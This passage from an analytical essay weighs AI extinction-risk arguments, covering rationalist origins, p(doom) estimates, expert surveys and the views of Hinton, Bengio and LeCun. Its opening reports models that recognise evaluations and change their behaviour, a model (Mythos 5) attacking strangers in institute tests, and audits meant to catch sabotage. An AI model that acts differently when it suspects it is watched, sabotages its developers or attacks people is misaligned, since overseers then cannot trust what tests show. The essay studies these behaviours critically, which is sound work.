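Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that it "treats the situation as a test" and lets this shape a choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's automated audits found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say which way the suspicion of being tested pushes the model's behaviour, or how far.

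If Mythos 5.1 was suspicious in 35% of the institute's runs, as it was in Anthropic's audits, suspicion alone would have cut the attack rate from 60% to about 39%. The actual rate was 0.3%, so training probably helped, unless the model was far more suspicious in the institute's runs than in the audits. It may well have been, and the institute's researchers say they can't confidently credit better alignment.

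Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks no real people are involved has less reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers therefore left Astra out of several comparisons, so its ability to recognize tests has already reduced what people can learn about it.

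Anthropic reported in early 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. It is less clear whether they would catch subtle sabotage. Tools that read a model's internal activity are most valuable in those cases, because they can reveal a suspicion that doesn't appear in the model's written output.

### Is understanding necessary?

Some critics think the worry holds AI to a standard that people apply to nothing else. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without an agreed explanation of how they remove consciousness. Nobody can trace how a large government department reaches its decisions, and everyone depends on other people whose brains they don't understand. An Anthropic leaflet preserved by the Longterm Wiki compares language models to the human brain to stress how little anyone understands the models. A critic could find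 the same comparison reassuring, since people manage to live and work with one another.

Networks are also far more open to inspection than brains, as Belrose and Pope argue. The institute's researchers repeatedly returned Mythos 5 to the moment before its attack, varied the information in its summary and watched what it did, which would be impossible with a person. The chain of thought, though flawed, also gives people something to read, whereas AlphaGo Zero gave no explanation for its moves. Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason in writing disclosed the hints more often than ordinary models from the same companies.

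The usual reply is that people trust anaesthetics and colleagues because of long experience, and because neither is too powerful to stop. A drug that was safe in a thousand patients last year is the same drug this year, and it works the same way in a clinical trial as in a hospital ward. People have always lived with one another, and someone who turns out to be dangerous is still only one person, whom others can dismiss or arrest. AI companies replace their models every few months, and the jump from 8% to 60% shows that experience with one model may be of little use in predicting how the next will behave.

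The critics are more convincing about systems that people can still contain. A laboratory that cuts off a model's internet access doesn't need to know why the model would attack strangers, and the institute now emphasises that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. But containment becomes less reliable as models get better at hacking, and companies sell these systems so that customers can connect them to email, bank accounts and other software. The reply is therefore strongest for the superhuman machines that MIRI has in mind, which nobody has any experience with.

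### A verdict on each kind of understanding

The mechanisms inside AI systems are becoming easier to understand. Researchers can now explain some behaviours of commercial models and assign a plausible function to most neurons in some large open models, which they couldn't do in 2023. Nobody can yet explain a whole model, and it is unknown whether progress has been as quick on the leading companies' unpublished models.

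The behaviour of AI systems is becoming harder to predict in one important respect, because the best models become too capable for existing tests to measure what they can do. Nobody knows whether their failures are harder to predict than those of earlier models, because nobody recorded forecasts to compare.

The aims of AI systems are becoming harder to judge. Developers still depend mainly on what models write and how they behave in tests, and both have become less informative in the newest generation. Tools for reading a model's internal activity could reverse this, but Anthropic does not yet trust its own tools enough to use them as its main evidence.

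## Do the movement's origins count against its conclusions?

Many of the people who warn about AI came to the subject through the rationalists. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm of September 2026, spent his formative years in rationalist circles in London. Josh Marshall, who edits the American political news site Talking Points Memo, mentions Coxon's background in *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He calls the popular versions of rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that what matters most is how our actions affect the far future) a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". It gives him "a lot of pause" that so many people who predict doom belong to that world. But he also warns that the absurdity of these ideas doesn't show that AI is fine.

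Some faults in the movement would give more reason to doubt its conclusions than others. Critics have accused the rationalists of inheriting their ideas from eugenics, talking mainly to one another, reasoning badly, founding a religion and mistreating people. Even if all these charges were true, some would have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

### Transhumanism and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the charge about eugenics in a 2024 paper. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds far beyond their current limits. Gebru and Torres argue that this ambition continues twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by controlling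 who has children, and that the desire to build AGI grew out of it. They say that the people building AGI still hold the old discriminatory attitudes, and that they talk about safety and benefiting humanity while avoiding responsibility for the harm their systems already do.

Part of this history is undisputed. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, later became president of the British Eugenics Society. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both wrote for the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to that list in which he used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

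*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) looks for the effects of this history in published research. It uses language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking the share on AI ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. But some of this contrast comes from the sorting rules. Each paper went into a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would count as ethics however dangerous its author thought the problem was.

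Even if this account of the movement's origins is right in every detail, the argument that AI could cause human extinction doesn't require anyone to rank people against one another, because it compares machines with people. Someone who thinks IQ tests are worthless can still worry about a machine that breaks into computers and resists attempts to stop it. The fear also has sources outside the movement, since Wiener and Turing worried about losing control of machines before the Extropian mailing list existed.

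Gebru and Torres mainly object to the attempt to build AGI, which many rationalists now want to ban. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, because nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is meant to do everything. Their concern about testing is close to the rationalists' worry about machines that nobody understands. Torres is also pessimistic about the future, writing in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) that the world's predicament has worsened since 2017 and that the decline seems to be accelerating.

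The complaint is also about priorities. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Critics reply that worrying about unlikely future disasters draws limited talent, money and attention away from people whom AI harms today. That is a good argument if the disasters are very unlikely, but someone has to show that separately, because a 10% chance of extinction would be hard to dismiss as a distraction.

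### A field that checks its own work

Also in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share moral commitments and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They looked at four activities that hold it together: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, and that the community spreads its views as members take jobs in companies, universities and government.

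The movement's original idea could go unchecked by outsiders even if everyone involved were honest and hard-working. For example, a student might read about AI risk on a forum, take its careers advice, win a grant and publish research on the same forum. Forecasters might then cite the research when they raise their estimates of the danger, and a donor might cite the forecasts when giving out more grants.

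A little evidence suggests that outside checks are rare. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, read ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. With such a very small sample, as many as 28% of alignment papers could still cite such a check, and Navaie did all the coding alone. Nine of the ten papers discussed their own limitations at some length.

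The rationalists' critics are almost as close-knit. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. Of the collaborations involving a safety specialist, 73.5% were with another safety specialist. The equivalent figure for ethics specialists was 68.2%. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. If a closed circle of co-authors is a reason to distrust warnings about extinction, it is nearly as good a reason to distrust the people who call those warnings a distraction.

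The prizes are less one-sided than the charge suggests. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its mind about AI. One of the two $50,000 top prizes went to Quintin Pope's essay against the "sharp left turn", and most of the other winners also gave reasons to worry less. In this respect the funder is unlike a church, which rarely pays people to argue against its doctrines. But the funder chose the questions and the judges, and people who thought the whole subject was silly were unlikely to enter.

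### Long chains and "moods with decimal points"

Pinker attacks the way rationalists reason, which bears more directly on their conclusions. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* quotes his email exchange with Hanania, in which he complained that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another until their conclusions are far from plausible. He wrote that their method "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain of hypotheticals". He considered this an occupational hazard of any community that prides itself on brainpower, and thought the same habit had led effective altruists from preventing malaria to planning to fill the galaxy with simulated minds.

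The arithmetic of long chains supports him up to a point. Someone who gives each of the six steps in the argument for extinction a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at 1.6%. The length of the chain is therefore a good reason to doubt very high estimates, but a much weaker reason to ignore the danger, since few people would board an aircraft with a 1.6% chance of crashing. Getting below 0.01% this way would require giving every step less than about a 22% chance.

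Pinker could fairly answer that these percentages are invented too. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". After Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure above 10% in September 2026, journalists made similar complaints about "p(doom)", the insiders' name for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people who can't keep track of all the complications make up a number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a percentage sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Her own article shows how such claims can become stronger when repeated. She quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", then describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by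 2030.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates from well-known people:

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 95% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% |
| Yann LeCun | below 0.01% |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of at least 9,500. Some of these people mean extinction, others include a permanent loss of control, and several have given different figures at other times, but different definitions can't explain a gap this large. If the figures were measurements, most of them would have to be badly wrong.

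A deeper objection comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would require having already made it. This rules out forecasting exactly how a future AI will work, but not forecasting that someone will succeed in building it. A person who couldn't solve any problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad could still have guessed in 2022 whether a machine would win a gold medal there by 2025. Popper's argument also doesn't support confident predictions that AI will be safe.

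Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, defends rough guesses in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She agrees that there is little reason to think such forecasts are reliable, but argues that a government that rushes or regulates a technology is already betting on what will happen. She would rather people state their guesses than leave them hidden. This seems right as long as nobody treats the guess as a finding. You can learn from Bengio's figure of 20% how worried he is, which is useful, but you would learn more from his reasons.

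Forecasts about the speed of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had underestimated it. Superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The rationalists' habit of expecting rapid progress was therefore a good guide over this period, but that doesn't show they are right about extinction.

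### Is it a religion?

Gebru and Torres compare the TESCREAL movements to Christianity because both offer a choice between paradise and apocalypse. The young Yudkowsky, who offered the Singularity as an interim meaning of life, fits the comparison well.

The movement also has a ritual, the Secular Solstice. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) describes the December 2025 ceremony, when nearly 500 people gathered in a Berkeley music hall for readings and songs with a band and a 28-person choir. The lights went out one by one. At the darkest point the organiser, Raymond Arnold, his voice breaking, told the audience that he didn't think they were going to make it. Arnold invented the ceremony in 2011, helps run LessWrong, and has called himself a sort of "village priest". By 2025 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50%.

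A ceremony is weak evidence about whether the belief behind it is true. People hold vigils against nuclear weapons, which are real. Ritual could still make it harder for people to change their minds, because someone whose friends, job and winter holiday all come from one community has a lot to lose by deciding that the community is mistaken.

The comparison would be more damaging if the rationalists behaved like sects that announce the end of the world, see the date pass and choose another. Yudkowsky has a little of this in his past. The 2010 deadline in his 1999 plan passed with neither a superintelligence nor the nanotechnology disaster he had feared. (He did change his mind about the plan long before the deadline, which is not what a sect usually does.)

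One insider, Valentine (2025), tried to guard against the habit in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He proposed that if 2028 comes and the situation feels basically the same as in 2025, the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom. He suspected that people would otherwise go on saying that AGI was just around the corner. He compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share automatically if it falls to a certain price. But a stop-loss order needs a definite price, and Valentine admitted that he couldn't say precisely what "basically the same" would mean. By almost any reading, late 2026 does not feel like the middle of 2025. Setting such a test is at least an attempt to avoid the habit, but this one needs a clearer condition for failure.

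Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, that AI safety has no standard argument and no single text for a critic to answer. They also charge, in the title, that no evidence could count against the stories. They have a reason to dislike the movement, since their critics say the company they run, Mechanize, will help destroy the world. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair when applied to Yudkowsky's prediction about the sharp left turn, which is too vague to test. It is less fair when applied to the worry that models misbehave when they have the chance, because the UK AI Security Institute tested that and could have found that they didn't.

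### Conduct in the community

In early 2023 *Time* published accounts by women who said they had been sexually harassed or abused among effective altruists, and *Bloomberg* published similar accounts from the Bay Area rationalist scene. Duncan adds that former participants have described some of the movement's psychological workshops as coercive. The Associated Press and other outlets have linked a small breakaway group, known as the Zizians, to six deaths. Its members had fallen out with MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality years earlier and protested against them.

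These allegations matter a great deal to the people involved and to anyone deciding whether to give the movement's institutions more power. They have almost no bearing on whether a very capable machine would resist being shut down. But if a group pressured people to accept its views, the number of people who accepted them would be weaker evidence that those views are true.

Pinker and Alexander have argued over how far criticism of this kind should go. Alexander accused Pinker of repeating, or promoting others who repeated, claims that people afraid of AI can't be trusted because they are male or live "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Both accept that distinction, and Scott Aaronson applied it to Yudkowsky in a comment under *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*. He wrote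 that Yudkowsky could be arrogant, wildly overconfident and messianic, and still deserve lasting credit for seeing the importance of alignment decades before most people did.

### Fifty readers of one book

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, and the structure is correct. If you can check an argument for yourself, you don't need to consider who made it. For example, nobody had to trust Alpöge or Claude to accept their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

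Nobody can fully check the argument that AI threatens human extinction, because several of its steps call for judgement. Most people who worry about AI rely at least partly on other people's views, so it matters where those views came from.

Suppose you give a claim a 1 in 10 chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 9. You ask someone who gets such questions right 60% of the time, only a little better than a coin toss. A "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds are now 1.5 to 9, which is a chance of 1 in 7, or about 14%.

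Now suppose you ask fifty people like this who have each studied the question alone. Thirty say yes and twenty say no. The noes cancel twenty of the yeses, which leaves ten, so the odds become

1.5¹⁰ / 9 ≈ 6.4,

or a chance of about 86%.

Suppose instead that only one of these people studied the question and wrote a book. Fifty readers believe it because they trust the author. All fifty say yes, but they are repeating a single judgement, so the chance is still only 14%. The independent judges provide far stronger evidence, even though twenty of them disagreed.

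Most readers do some thinking of their own. Suppose everyone accepts the book if its argument is sound, but each reader has a 5% chance of noticing if it is flawed. The chance that all fifty would miss a flaw is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so their agreement raises the chance that the claim is true from 14% to about 68%. But if readers who notice a flaw lose interest and stop coming to the meetings, a visitor will meet only believers whether or not the argument is sound, and their agreement leaves the chance at 14%.

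The rationalists resemble the reading group in some respects. Many of them learned the argument from Yudkowsky's essays or Bostrom's book, and people who found it silly had little reason to stay. But they have not simply copied their estimates from Yudkowsky. Christiano's estimate is about half of Yudkowsky's, and the two have argued in public for years. If Barnett and colleagues are right that no single text unites the field, its members can't all be repeating the same book. Their agreement therefore represents more than one separate judgement, but probably far fewer than the size of the movement suggests.

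People who think AI is likely to kill everyone may avoid working on it, so a company or university department can end up full of people who think it won't. A reader who discounts the views on LessWrong because the site attracts believers should also discount the views in those workplaces.

### What do other AI researchers think?

One way around the problem is to ask experts outside the movement, but the answers depend heavily on which experts are asked. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. People at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave an average 24% chance that human-level machine intelligence would result in an existential catastrophe. Among the hundred most cited AI researchers, those who replied gave an average of 8%.

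A more recent and starker example comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey of people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard. Before it began, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered an almost identical question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard researchers think the gap is largely because the audience chose to come.

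That 2023 figure comes from the series of surveys that Grace has led since 2016. She works on AI risk and has had funding from people who worry about it, so her methods deserve a close look. For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues. The team offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

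Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Others answered versions that specified the next hundred years, or a human failure to control the machines. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. These answers cover disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone could answer 10% while thinking that most people would survive.

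AI Impacts has good evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers were keener to reply. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning they had discussed it a few times at most, the median was also 5%. About 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, so few sceptics can have quit over the questions about extinction.

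The low response rate still leaves room for doubt. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, the true median would be zero, but about 7% of the researchers invited would still have given a figure of 5% or more. Even in this worst case, which is very unlikely, that is well over a thousand researchers, too many to dismiss as a clique.

It is less certain that these researchers can judge the risk well. They are experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects. In the same survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap shows how much a question's wording can change the answer. Someone who has barely thought about extinction may also write 5% to mean "unlikely" when 0.5% would express their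 view just as well.

So the surveys are strong evidence that worry about the risk extends far beyond the rationalists, even though they are weak evidence that the risk is 5%. Grace similarly thinks they refute the old claim that nobody who worked on AI was worried, even if the numbers are unreliable. Many researchers will have heard about the risk from Musk, Bostrom or the newspapers, so their worry isn't wholly independent of the movement. But the publicity that followed ChatGPT isn't the only cause, because the median was already 5% in 2016.

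Concern among AI researchers may also be growing. According to Alexander, more than half of respondents to Grace's 2024 survey put the risk at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People can want to slow down for many reasons, so that result is weaker evidence of concern about extinction.

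### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about specific ideas from AI safety. 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least concerned.

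Field takes this as a sign that the basic concepts of AI safety need to be explained better. He may be right, if experts who learn the arguments find them convincing. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and that would produce the same pattern. Separating the two explanations would require teaching the concepts to a random half of a group of experts and then comparing how worried the two halves are.

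Not everyone who knows the arguments well is convinced by them. David Thorstad knows the literature on instrumental convergence in detail and rejects the strong version of the thesis. Pope and Belrose also know Yudkowsky's arguments very well and are not convinced.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to spend eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed. The worried group consisted mainly of specialists in AI and existential risk, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Neither group had changed its estimates much by the end, when the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median worried participant gave 20%.

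Both groups had spent weeks on the other side's case, so ignorance of it can't explain the disagreement. They didn't disagree much about the next few years either. The researchers looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap between the groups, such as an independent evaluator finding that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the best of these would have closed only a small part of it. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to some extremely bad outcome in that time, and the worried group gave 40%.

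The researchers concluded that the two groups had different views of how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slow and thought a claim as extraordinary as extinction needed much stronger evidence. The worried participants thought the arrival of minds more capable than ours would be so unusual that past experience was a poor guide. Neither outlook is unique to rationalists, though someone who spends years on LessWrong is surely more likely to adopt the second.

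The superforecasters' case has weakened somewhat since then, because they predicted the speed of AI progress poorly. But those errors were about AI's abilities, and we can't yet check the worried participants' forecasts about extinction. We also can't tell from the study which view is more common, because it had only 22 participants and the organisers chose them because they disagreed.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

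Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. None of them owed his career or his ideas about AI to the rationalists. In 2023, Hinton and Bengio began warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction.

Hinton had known the argument for years. In a conversation the *New Yorker* reported in 2015, Bostrom asked him why he continued his research if he expected people to misuse it, and Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet." At the time he thought machines as intelligent as people were many decades away. He changed his mind after seeing what large language models could do, and gave a reason from his own work. Two copies of a neural network can learn from different data and then combine what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, while people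 have to use words to pass on what they know, which is vastly slower. Hinton came to think this might make digital minds a better form of intelligence than ours.

Bengio also changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. He had signed the mild open letter of 2015 but had not treated the subject as urgent. Both men are better witnesses than two more readers of the Sequences would be, because they had heard the argument, had not acted on it for years, and were then persuaded by evidence they were unusually well qualified to judge.

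LeCun saw the same evidence and was not persuaded. He has put the risk below 0.01%, less than the risk from an asteroid. He thinks language models lack the understanding of the physical world and the ability to plan that a dangerous machine would need. He also thinks engineers will be able to build later systems with goals and limits that keep them under control. Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. That is a reason to check LeCun's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, just as Yudkowsky's connection to the Extropians mailing list doesn't show that his are.

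If all three were independent judges of the kind in the example, LeCun would cancel out one of the others, and the remaining vote would raise a 10% chance to 14%. The increase may be smaller than that, because the three men have worked together and influenced one another since the 1980s. LeCun's view can at least be tested. He expects language models to fail at planning, and he expects designers to be able to set reliable limits on what a machine will do. Models now complete tasks long enough to count against the first expectation, and the attacks by Mythos 5 are a bad sign for the second, although he has a different kind of machine in mind.
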